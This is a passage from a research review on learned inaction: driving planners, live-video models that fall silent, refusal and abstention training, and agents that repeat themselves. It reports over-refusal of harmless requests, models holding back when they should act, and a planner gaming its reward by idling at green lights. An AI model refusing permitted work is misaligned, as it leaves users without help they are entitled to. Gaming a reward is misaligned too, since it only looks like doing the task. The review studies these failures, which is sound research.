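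It's unsurprising that a planner that controls steering and acceleration does better when its inputs include its own speed, but more informative that cloning gained nothing from it. Canevaro and colleagues think cloning learned misleading correlations from these inputs. That is plausible, but the scores don't show how each planner used its speed.

They also don't show that practice reduced stalling. The nearest measure is nuPlan's check for cars that get stuck, in scenes that last only 15 seconds. The planner trained with reinforcement learning passed in 98.9% of scenes with replayed traffic and 98.6% of scenes with traffic that reacts to the car. Diffusion Planner, a larger model trained by imitation, passed in 99.9% and 96.7%. So the planner that practiced got stuck slightly more often with replayed traffic and less often with reactive traffic.

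### Learning to wait at a green light

Practice can also cause inaction in a policy that was not trained by imitation. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an existing reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up points at every step for matching the speed, position and direction set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning the speed points while the light is red.

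In CARLA, traffic lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that the planner sometimes learned to sit through the green until the next red, because waiting avoided the risk of a collision.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can pay. Suppose the car earns one point per step for having the right speed, with ten steps a second, and that each later step counts 1% less than the one before, as in Roach's training. The light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30. A car that stays put earns nothing on green but a point per step on red, which is worth about 59 points in total from the start of a green. If it drives perfectly except for a chance c of crashing at each step, which ends the episode, driving is worth

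1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − c)).

A beginner that crashes after 10 seconds on average has c = 0.01, so driving is worth about 50 points, which is less than waiting. Driving becomes better only once the car can go about 14 seconds between crashes. A policy that always waits gets no practice at driving, so it may take a long time to reach that point.

In many training runs, the car eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but some of the habit remained. In one example, the trained car slowed from 4 to 3 meters per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red light.

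The problem was worse when each training update averaged over 1,024 samples of experience instead of 256. The average driving score fell from 34 to 2, and on many routes the planner got stuck not driving, which still earned good rewards for position and direction.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced these points with a reward for making progress:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − T

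The penalty factors fall below 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision or running a red light ends the episode, and T then subtracts one point. T is kept small compared with the 100 points available for a whole route, so that a policy early in training isn't penalized for starting to drive. Standing still earns nothing, and an episode also ends if the car stays below 0.1 meters per second for 90 seconds.

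With 256 samples per update, the new reward scored 21, worse than the old one. With 1,024 it scored 38, and after much longer training with even larger updates the planner reached 64, two points above the best imitation planner in the comparison. But it completed only 82% of its routes, compared with 96% for the imitation planner. Jaeger and colleagues attribute most of its remaining infractions to missed highway exits and to other cars that run red lights and hit it. They don't report how often it stalled.

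Canevaro and colleagues' reward avoids the green-light trap differently. The recorded driver leaves when the light changes, so a car that keeps waiting falls behind. Their planner's score also varied much less with update size, staying between 82 and 87 for updates of 128 to 2,048 samples.

Behavior cloning can help even when the reward favors standing still. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system by Lu and colleagues whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. If the surrounding traffic had reacted to the car, the best policy would have been never to move. The car learned to drive partly because its training included behavior cloning, and partly because the traffic was replayed and would hit the car if it stood still.

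The starting state can matter too. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained another version of their planner with separate rewards for comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe distance. A stationary car earns all three in full, but the planner still learned to drive because each scene began with the car already moving at the human driver's speed. In preliminary tests in CARLA, where the car didn't start at that speed, the same kind of reward made the planner worse.

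## Do language models that watch a video stream learn to stay silent?

Language models that watch live video face a problem much like the red light. A user might ask such a model to say when the kettle boils. The model receives the video about a second at a time, and at each step it must either speak or output a silence token. Silence is nearly always the right choice, so silence tokens dominate the training data, and a model that copies those data accurately may never report that the kettle is boiling.

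### How much of the training data is silence

*Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the roughly 5,400 hours of footage used to train AURA 2.0, a model that comments on live video. Silence was the correct choice in 96.3%, 94.9% and 96.7% of the decisions in the three stages of training. One dataset used in *STREAMMIND* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had 310 silent frames for every frame with a response.

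With 96.3% silence, there are 26 silences for every remark. As in the red-light example, speaking becomes the more likely choice only if the visual cue is more than 26 times as common at moments that call for a remark as at other moments. At a ratio of 310 to 1, the cue has to be more than 310 times as common.

In *MOSS-VL Technical Report*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that waits whenever silence is the most likely next token. They report that if every token has the same weight in training, "the model simply learns to stay silent", but they give no figures for this failure. Their remedy combines focal loss with class weights. They recalculate these weights for each training batch so that silence and speech have equal total weight before the focal factor applies.

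The silence seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from language models in general. In *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2026) prompted commercial and open models not specially trained for live video to decide every second whether to comment on a sports broadcast. These models talked too much, describing the scene continuously instead of waiting for key moments.

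### Tuning the weight on silence

StreamMind, a system by Ding and colleagues, uses a small network called a gate to control when the language model runs. The gate starts as a copy of the language model's first four layers. It receives the user's request and a summary of the video so far, and outputs either silence or a response. In training, the researchers gave silence a weight of W and responses a weight of 1 − W.

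They tested several weights on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, and on soccer matches with commentary. The table shows how often the system responded at the right time.

| Weight on silence, Ego4D | Correct timing, Ego4D | Weight on silence, soccer | Correct timing, soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as responses | 31.4% | Same as responses | 31.3% |
| 0.10 | 41.3% | 0.01 | 50.4% |
| 0.12 | 42.2% | 0.02 | 51.6% |
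| 0.15 | 43.3% | 0.03 | 52.2% |
| 0.17 | 40.2% | 0.04 | 44.7% |
| 0.20 | 35.4% | 0.05 | 41.2% |

Only the weight changes within each dataset, so this is good evidence that the weight matters. Timing got worse on both sides of the best value, presumably because a higher weight makes the gate miss moments when it should speak and a lower one makes it speak when it shouldn't. A second measure, which also reflects whether the gate stays silent when it should, was highest at the same two weights. But Ding and colleagues don't count false alarms separately. The drop of more than seven points on soccer between weights of 0.03 and 0.04 is surprisingly sharp, so some of it may be noise.

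The paper proposes choosing the weight by the rule W ≈ 10P, where P is the ratio of silence to responses. It gives this ratio as 310:1 for Ego4D and 71:1 for soccer. That would make the weight for Ego4D 3,100, so P must be the inverse ratio. The rule then predicts weights of about 0.03 (10/310) for Ego4D and 0.14 (10/71) for soccer. But the best weights in the table are 0.15 for Ego4D and 0.03 for soccer, so the predictions fit only if the two datasets are swapped.

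The most likely explanation is that the published ratios are the wrong way round. The system's average timing error was about seven times as large on soccer as on Ego4D, which we might expect if the soccer commentators spoke less often than the Ego4D narrators. Even with the ratios swapped, the rule is based on only two datasets.

If they are swapped, silence still had about ten times the total weight of responses at the best setting for each dataset. Equal total weights might give silence too little weight. For example, suppose a visual cue appears on 95% of the frames that call for a remark and on 5% of the others, and the model speaks whenever it appears. With 310 silent frames per remark, the model would make about 16 unwanted remarks for every good one.

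### Two models that stopped speaking

StreamMind's gate still spoke at the right time in 31% of cases without any reweighting. Two other models stopped speaking altogether.

In *AURA*, Lu, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained the predecessor of AURA 2.0, which makes one decision per second. Their loss divides the weight of each silence by the number of silences in the training example. In an example with 29 silences and one reply, each silence has a weight of 1/29, so together they count as much as the decision to reply.

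Training the model with the ordinary loss instead reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to zero on a test where it has to alert the user when something happens, because it stayed silent at every step.

This comparison also changed which replies counted toward the loss. AURA's loss leaves out every reply but the last in each example, because the video that justified earlier replies may no longer be in view, while the ordinary loss included them. That gave the comparison model more examples of speaking, which should have made it speak more often, so the weight on silence is still the most likely cause of the collapse.

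*BLIP-Live* (Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The researchers mask many of the repeated silences during training, leaving them out of the loss while the model still receives the frames. With masking, the model scored 56.5 out of 100 on web videos and 43.8 on first-person videos. Without masking, and with the rest of the training unchanged, it scored 0.0 on both, which the researchers attribute to a collapse into permanent silence.

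### Other ways to favor speech

In *Streaming Video Instruction Tuning*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Streamo to choose between silence, standby and response. Standby means that something relevant has started but the model needs to see more. These labels appeared in a ratio of 12:3:2, a much milder imbalance than in the other datasets.

Changing the training loss raised scores on three tasks where the answer becomes available only after the question. On one, where the model has to wait for a clue and then respond, it scored 41.7% with the ordinary loss, 49.2% with fixed class weights, and 82.5% with focal loss and frequency weights. With the same three losses, in that order, it scored 6.5%, 18.6%, and 27.9% on the second task and 21.0%, 41.0%, and 50.7% on the third. A second underlying model gave similar results.

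The first gain in each case is due to the weights, because nothing else changed between the ordinary loss and the fixed-weight loss. The second gain could come from the focal factor, which reduces the weight of silences that the model already predicts confidently, or from recalculating the weights for each batch, because Xia and colleagues changed both at once. The better loss didn't favor responses more on average, since the fixed weights made a response count 6.7 times as much as a silence and the label counts imply a frequency weight of about 6.

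Yao and colleagues' own model gives a weight of 1 to the first silence after a remark, 0.8 to each repeated silence and 1.5 to the token that begins a response. These weights resemble the changepoint weights for driving because they emphasize the moments when the expert switches between speaking and staying quiet.

The researchers tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for repeated silences, keeping the other weights fixed. The average score rose with the weight, so lowering it did not help. They think the higher weight prevented badly timed responses, but they don't report how many there were. Their question-answering score also penalizes ten badly timed responses only as much as one missed answer. They found that a weight of 1 made the model stay silent too often on tasks that require frequent speech, such as narration.

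Besides the silence token, the token that ends the assistant's turns can also teach a model to stop talking. In ordinary chat data, this token closes each turn. In a video stream, a turn often ends only because the user has interrupted, and the assistant may still have more to say. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* reports that when this token was excluded from the loss, with no other change, the model spoke 39% more often and its replies were 68% longer on average. The report doesn't give the share of the extra remarks that were useful.

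### Silence for the right reason

Ranasinghe and colleagues give the clearest counts of false alarms in another experiment, where they removed their model's third label, "hold". This label marks frames where an event is still going on but the model has already reported it. The next table shows the results.

| Videos | Hold label | Replies | Useful replies | Replies that repeated earlier content |
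|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Yes | 978 | 75.1% | 15% |
| Web | No | 2,840 | 25.8% | 65% |
| First-person | Yes | 1,955 | 42.2% | 40% |
| First-person | No | 4,950 | 16.7% | 75% |

The percentages imply about 730 useful replies on the web videos and about 825 on the first-person videos, with or without the hold label. The label therefore removed thousands of useless replies and almost no useful ones. Changing a weight usually trades missed remarks for false alarms, but this label let the model distinguish an event it had already reported from a new one. The driving policy that learned when to stop similarly had both fewer stalls and fewer red-light violations.

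Some scores can hide both excessive silence and excessive speech. A model that never replies still gets 0.25 out of 1 on PAUC, an older measure, and replies outside the right time window don't affect the score. On the web videos, PAUC was almost the same with the hold label (45.3%) as without it (45.4%), although the model without the label spoke nearly three times as often.

Ranasinghe and colleagues also tuned two sets of instructions for the same untrained model, one to maximize PAUC and one to maximize a score that penalizes unnecessary replies. On first-person videos, the version tuned for PAUC spoke 48 times as often as it should have. Ten people compared the two versions on 20 samples and preferred the one tuned for the other score in 94% of ratings for web videos and 97% for first-person videos.

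Models that don't collapse into silence can still have poor timing. StreamArena tests whether a model speaks when a specified event happens and stays quiet until then. Li and colleagues report scores for three models trained with losses that counteract the excess of silence: 12.8% for AURA 2.0, 11.8% for MOSS-VL and 3.7% for the original AURA, compared with 91.5% for people.

### Imbalance or copying?

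A video model meets some of the four conditions for an inaction attractor. Most of its training labels are silence, and the cue for speaking can be hard to recognize. Some models also receive their own past silences as input. AURA's input, for example, includes its silence tokens from the last 30 seconds.

The remaining condition, that inaction recreates the input that led to it, holds only partly. A stopped car's camera keeps showing the same junction, but a video can change while the model stays silent, for example when a kettle boils. A silent model therefore keeps getting new chances to speak, although it may never get another chance to report an event it missed.

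Silence is probably more likely to reinforce itself when the user is waiting for the model. *Temporally-Grounded Language Generation* (Yu and Chai, 2025) tested models on videos of people following an assistant's instructions. In live use, if the assistant didn't give the next instruction, the person might stand and wait, and the picture would barely change. But these tests used recordings, which continued whatever the model did.

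Label imbalance can hurt a model even if the model can't copy its past silences. StreamMind's gate doesn't receive its earlier outputs, yet it scored 12 percentage points lower on Ego4D and 21 lower on soccer with equal weights for silence and responses than with the best weights.

AURA and BLIP-Live, which trained on sequences containing earlier silences, collapsed completely under the ordinary loss. We would expect this if copying made the imbalance worse, but the three systems also differ in their networks, data and tests, so we can't conclude that from comparing them.

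Yu and Chai came closer to removing both causes. They started from VideoLLM-Online, an earlier model that learns to output an end-of-text token on every silent frame. Because this training makes the model too quiet, its developers let it stay silent only if the probability of that token is above a threshold, 0.725 by default. Yu and Chai raised the threshold to 0.8 for one test because the model still spoke too little. At 0.8, the model speaks if it assigns more than a 20% chance to something other than silence. Like making OpenVLA's rival take its second most likely action, this changes how the output is chosen without changing the training.

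Their model, VLM-TSI, learns to predict a token that marks the start of speech. Its training data has no silence labels, and frames without speech add nothing to the loss. When it runs, its input contains the words it has spoken but not the markers for starting and stopping. It outperformed VideoLLM-Online on both content and timing, and the researchers say it no longer needed a threshold.

This experiment doesn't show which change helped, because VLM-TSI removes the silence labels and the silence markers together. It also lets the model receive new frames while it is speaking, which could itself improve its timing. And removing the markers may not hide past silence, since a long run of frames with no words between them still shows that the model has said nothing, much as successive camera images reveal a car's speed.

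None of these experiments separates the effect of imbalance from the effect of copying. A direct test would train the same model on the same data, with its past silences either visible or hidden, at several weights on silence. The hidden version would also have to conceal the gaps those silences leave, for example by using a gate that receives no record of past speech.

Researchers could also test a trained model by varying the number of silence tokens before the current frame while keeping the video and the user's request fixed. If the model became less likely to speak as the run of silences grew, it would be relying on its own past silence. Yu's experiment with the robot gripper used the same kind of intervention, flipping one input to see whether the policy copied it.

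### Models that listen and talk at once

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they also have to decide continuously whether to say something. There is little evidence that they collapse into silence. Lu and colleagues tried the live mode of MiniCPM-o 4.5, which takes in video and sound while producing text and speech. They found that it "often becomes silent" and could give irrelevant responses on streams longer than two minutes, so they left this mode out of their comparisons. They don't report how often it went silent or whether it recovered.

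The model still sometimes speaks at the right time, since it scored 7.5% on StreamArena's test of unprompted speech. Ranasinghe and colleagues also tested Gemini-Live 2.5, Google's model for live conversation, with its default setup. It scored zero on two of their four sets of videos, which could mean it stayed silent or spoke without saying anything useful.

These observations don't identify a cause. A speech model might go quiet because its training data contain too much silence or because it can't handle a long stream of video and sound. Testing the first explanation would require changing the weight on silence while keeping the rest of the training the same, as Ding and colleagues did for video.

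## Does training on refusals make a language model refuse by default?

A refusal is another way for a language model to do nothing. Developers teach it by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. If those were the only examples, the model could fit them perfectly by declining everything, so developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined training error as

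α × (error on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answers to harmless requests),

where α sets the balance between the two.

Over-refusal is when a model declines harmless requests. It often happens with requests that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", an example from Kim and Kim's *Refuse without Refusal* (2026).

### Training on harmful requests alone

The clearest test of whether training on refusals makes a model refuse by default comes from research on tokenization. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and an unusual split can get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B to treat unusual splits like normal ones. A frozen copy of the model was given the normal split and supplied the target response.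 This copy refused nearly all harmful requests, so the targets for those were mostly refusals.

The main run used 5,600 prompts, 28% of them harmful and the rest ordinary instructions. Other runs used only one kind of prompt. The researchers then tested each model on 100 new ordinary instructions and 250 safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones.

| Training prompts | Ordinary instructions refused | Safe but alarming requests refused |
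|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Harmless only | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Mixed | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Harmful only | 46.5% | 61.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse nearly half of all ordinary instructions, even though the training targets only repeated what it already did. Training on mixed data almost entirely prevented this. The model then refused 9.7% of ordinary instructions in one training run and an average of 6.8% over three runs, which is close to the original rate.

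A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of each reply. In a check on misspelled prompts, it missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model. Even at the highest miss rate, the original model's refusal rate would rise only from 3.0% to about 4.3%, so the effect of harmful-only training is far too large to be a counting error.

### Harmless phrases in harmful requests

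Ordinary instructions helped much less in experiments by Xue and colleagues, who taught refusal to "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which answer most harmful requests.

They attribute over-refusal to refusal triggers, which are harmless wording that appears in harmful training requests and becomes linked to refusing. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful requests with the harmful part removed. For example, a request about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally.

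Before refusal training, the uncensored Llama declined 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it declined all the rewritten requests. When the training also included harmless examples, each with four times the weight of a harmful one, it still declined 71.4%. With the same weighting, it declined 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the details.

Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples built from the triggers. The table shows the results for Llama.

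| Harmless examples | Everyday requests refused | Math problems refused | Safe but alarming requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Matched to the triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked much better, although refusal rates mostly stayed above their level before refusal training. The examples also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.4% to 8.0%. When the researchers taught refusals by reinforcement learning, that share rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

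Surprisingly, a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused almost every math problem. But Qwen refused 30.4% of them, and Llama refused none after reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup.

The similarity of the harmless examples seems to matter more than their number. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to between 55% and 60%. The model also answered fewer harmful requests, about 4% of them.

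A short calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose a phrase such as "explain the steps" appears in H harmful training requests and B harmless ones, and each harmless example has weight w. Among the examples with that phrase, the weighted share of refusals is

H / (H + wB).

If none of the general instructions contain the phrase, B is zero and the share is 100%, regardless of the weight or the number of instructions. If H is 100, adding 100 harmless requests with the phrase lowers the share to 50%. The phrase then no longer predicts refusal, and the model has to use the request's purpose instead. Real instructions contain some of these phrases, so B is usually small but not zero.

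This remedy therefore breaks a spurious correlation more than it fixes a ratio. The red-light recording contained a go frame that training could weight more heavily, but here the data lack the examples the model needs, in which a familiar phrase serves a harmless purpose. The phrase is a nuisance variable, as in causal confusion.

Wolf and colleagues may have needed only general instructions because their model could already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. Their ordinary test instructions also came from the same collection as the training instructions.

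### The wording of the refusal

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only how the training replies declined the harmful requests. Those replies contained a stock refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both.

After training on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of safe but alarming requests. After training on explanations alone, it answered 71%, and when the explanations named the specific action requested, it answered 80%. The ratio of harmful to harmless requests was the same throughout, so it can't explain the improvement. Training on explanations alone made the model slightly less safe. It answered 6% of one set of harmful requests, up from 2%, and stayed at 2% on another.

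Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to individual words. To test this, they added a refusal sentence only to training replies whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, a drop of eight questions out of 50. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% when they chose that word but also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other four.

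A predictable opening can cause over-refusal even without an apology. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of safe but alarming requests. This may happen because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so an opening it learned alongside warnings tends to lead to another warning. Consistent with this, the model answered 60% of the requests when the stock refusal came at the end of the reply, up from 39% when it came at the start.

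### Learning to say "I don't know"

Developers also train models to abstain from giving a definite answer when they don't know it. In a common method, they first ask the model many questions. The training target is then the correct answer for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for the rest. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that lucky guesses and formatting errors put some questions in the wrong group.

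The ratio matters more here. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share with real answers. Models trained on fewer real answers made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers. Weights produce the same trade-off at the red light, probably because the cue is weak in both cases. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. On the tenth of questions closest to its decision boundary, the classifier did little better than chance.

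Abstention training can cause over-abstention, where a model abstains on questions it could have answered. In one test, each question came with a passage containing the answer. Before abstention training, the model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. After the common method, it got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong, so it lost about ten correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding 17 mistakes. One version of An and colleagues' own method, which removes ambiguous training examples, got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. It abstained even more but scored higher on a measure that combines answering and abstaining.

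In the October 2026 revision of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues found that simply giving models an option to abstain can make them abstain more. They added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions that all had definite answers. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect.

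When asked again without the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Since guessing would give 50%, they may have known only about a third of the answers, and much of the abstention could have been due to uncertainty. Instruction tuning increased abstention in small Gemma 4 models but made little difference in the larger ones.

Models also often fail to abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight. Depending on the dataset, models abstained anywhere from almost never to nearly always, and larger models did hardly any better. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. These models are now old, but the results show that a model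 can learn to abstain in some situations without abstaining by default.

### Over-refusal in models released in 2026

Refusal rates in 2026 varied widely by model and subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless biology research prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all prompts, including the riskier ones. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text environments, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of items, Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, and the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. These four models, out of 20 tested, produced all the refusals that *GlobeBench* attributes to providers.

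The same model can refuse often on one test and never on another. On laboratory questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 ranked last of four models on every benchmark where it refused a significant share of questions, but first on the questions it answered.

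Some of these refusals may come from separate filters rather than the model's training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) counts blocks by providers' filters separately because earlier conversation cannot change them.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) comes closer to measuring inaction, because it tests whether models proceed with an action or hold back. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

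### Does one refusal lead to another?

Refusal training can meet two of the four conditions for an inaction attractor. Refusals can dominate the training examples that contain a particular phrase, and harmful and harmless purposes can be hard to tell apart. But a refusal doesn't normally recreate the request that caused it, because the user writes something new. A loop is possible only if the refusal stays in the conversation and makes the next one more likely, and starting a new conversation removes it.

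Jordan tested this on nine models in August 2026 by asking them for opinions, such as which institution of a certain type deserved some criticism. Jordan made each request on its own, after the model had refused an unrelated request, or after it had answered a harmless question on the same topic. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After a harmless question |
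|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The earlier refusal clearly reduced compliance on five models and increased it on two. But the harmless question reduced compliance on all nine, often by as much or more, so the refusal itself may not have caused the drops. The comparison is imperfect because only the harmless question was on the same topic as the request.

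Requests from public benchmarks provide better evidence of a loop. For each model, Jordan selected requests that it had refused on some attempts but not others. For the five models with at least 20 such requests, an earlier refusal lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 percentage points, while an earlier harmless question made little difference. These figures are rough because Jordan tried each request only once in each condition.

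Users can often escape such a loop by changing the request. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of them. Changing the request resembles nudging an idle robot arm to give its policy a new view, except that the user no longer gets what they first asked for.

Refusals show little sign of building up over longer interactions. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes only one conversation, 86 turns long, in which a model repeatedly declined to discuss its own provider but answered other requests normally. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals of harmful tasks after one exchange with refusals over many turns. Four models refused more often over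 many turns and four refused less often, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

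## Do language-model agents repeat themselves or stop early for the same reason?

A language-model agent writes an action, such as a click or a command, receives the result and writes the next action without waiting for the user. The actions and results stay in its context, the text the model reads before each step. After 20 steps, the context holds 20 of the agent's own actions, which the model can copy.

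Copying seems to explain some of the repetition in language-model agents. There is much less evidence that it makes them stop early, and many agents keep acting even when a task is impossible.

### How a longer history can hurt

Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples in their context. An agent's earlier actions look like examples too, even when they were mistakes. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call the resulting tendency of agents to imitate their own past responses "conversational inertia". It resembles the copycat problem, but the driving policies learned from demonstrations to copy their past actions, while a language model can already do this before being trained as an agent.

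The researchers tested three models in eight text environments: an online shop, household chores, Minecraft-style crafting, a maze, a frozen lake with holes, Hangman, the number puzzle 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Some agents received only the last six turns, where a turn is one observation and the agent's response. Others received the full history, with a cap of 20 to 60 turns in most environments. The table shows average scores out of 100 and results for two remedies.

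| Model | Last six turns | Full history | Periodic clearing | Clearing and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 54.4 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.0 | 64.6 | 71.1 | Not tested |

The two smaller open models each scored about ten points lower with the full history. Qwen3-8B's score in the maze fell from 74 to 39. GPT-4o-mini lost little on average, and did better with the full history in the shop and on the chores. The agents sampled their actions from the model's probabilities. Always taking the most likely action would have made loops more common.

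### Clearing the history

The first remedy lets the history grow to 12 turns, cuts it back to the latest turn, and repeats. On average, the agent reads about as much as it would with a fixed six-turn window. But a fixed window always contains the last six actions, so a loop can keep itself going. Cutting the history back regularly removes nearly all of the past actions from what the agent reads.

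Clearing raised Qwen3-8B's average by four points over the fixed window, well beyond the standard error of about 0.6. The gains were largest in the maze and the crafting game, with none on the chores or in Hangman. A history can be too short, because an agent may need to remember which cupboards it has already searched. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2 when it always kept only one turn, lower than with six.

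### Training against the long-history action

The second remedy changes the model. At each step of a practice run, Wan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose one action from its full history and another from the last six turns. They carried out the full-history action, so the practice runs went through the kinds of situation that inertia produces. They then trained the model to prefer the other action, leaving out steps where the two were the same. For each pair, the training loss was

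−log σ(β [log(π(a_short | c) / π₀(a_short | c)) − log(π(a_long | c) / π₀(a_long | c))]).

Here c is the short history, a_short and a_long are the two actions, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model makes the short-history action more likely relative to the long-history one.

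The training needs no expert or reward, because it assumes the short-history action is usually better. It raised Qwen3-8B's average by 3.6 points with clearing, 2.5 with the six-turn window and 4.6 with the full history. The researchers collected the 8,000 training pairs in the same eight environments they used for testing, so these gains may not carry over to new kinds of task.

Llama gained only 1.2 points from both remedies together, compared with 7.6 for Qwen. Wan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker inertia. Llama repeated its last action on 17% of maze steps and 6% of crafting steps, compared with 22% and 28% for Qwen. But the full history hurt Llama almost exactly as much as it hurt Qwen, so something other than repeating the last action must account for much of the harm, at least for Llama. Repeating an action also isn't always a mistake, since walking down a corridor requires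 it.

### Does attention to past responses cause the repetition?

Part of the evidence that models copy their earlier responses comes from attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Wan and colleagues found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a response, it tends to attend to tokens near the tenth position of its earlier responses. They call this diagonal attention and measure it as the share of attention that falls within five tokens of the matching position, averaged over the final layer's attention heads.

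Diagonal attention averaged about 2.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for Llama. Clearing lowered it by 7% of its value, and preference training lowered it by more than 10%. Attention to all earlier responses also grew as the history got longer, while attention to the user's side of the exchange stayed fairly stable.

These figures fit the copying account but don't establish it. Every response has the same format, a thought followed by an action, so a model might attend to matching positions just to reproduce that format. Clearing also removes text, which changes much more than attention. The researchers don't claim to have identified a cause. A stronger test would block diagonal attention while leaving the history in place, then count how often the agent repeated itself.

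They came closer to an intervention in the maze, where they planted either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left) as the first four moves of the history. The agent then started from the same position in both cases and had 60 steps to reach the goal. The agents did much worse after the loop, where the one with a six-turn window scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 for the one whose history was periodically cleared.

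The planted moves left the six-turn window within a few steps, but their effect lasted for the whole run, probably because the agent had copied the loop by then and its own moves had replaced the planted ones. This is good evidence that past behavior in the context can sustain itself, but it doesn't show that diagonal attention is the mechanism. The two openings also differed in what the agent had observed of the maze.

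### Keeping to an earlier answer

A model can also copy its own earlier reasoning. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user supplies a problem piece by piece, or states it wrongly and then corrects it. In one example, a user asks how to travel somewhere urgently and later tightens the budget. The model keeps its plan of hailing a ride and suggests spending time looking for a carpool, even though the trip is urgent.

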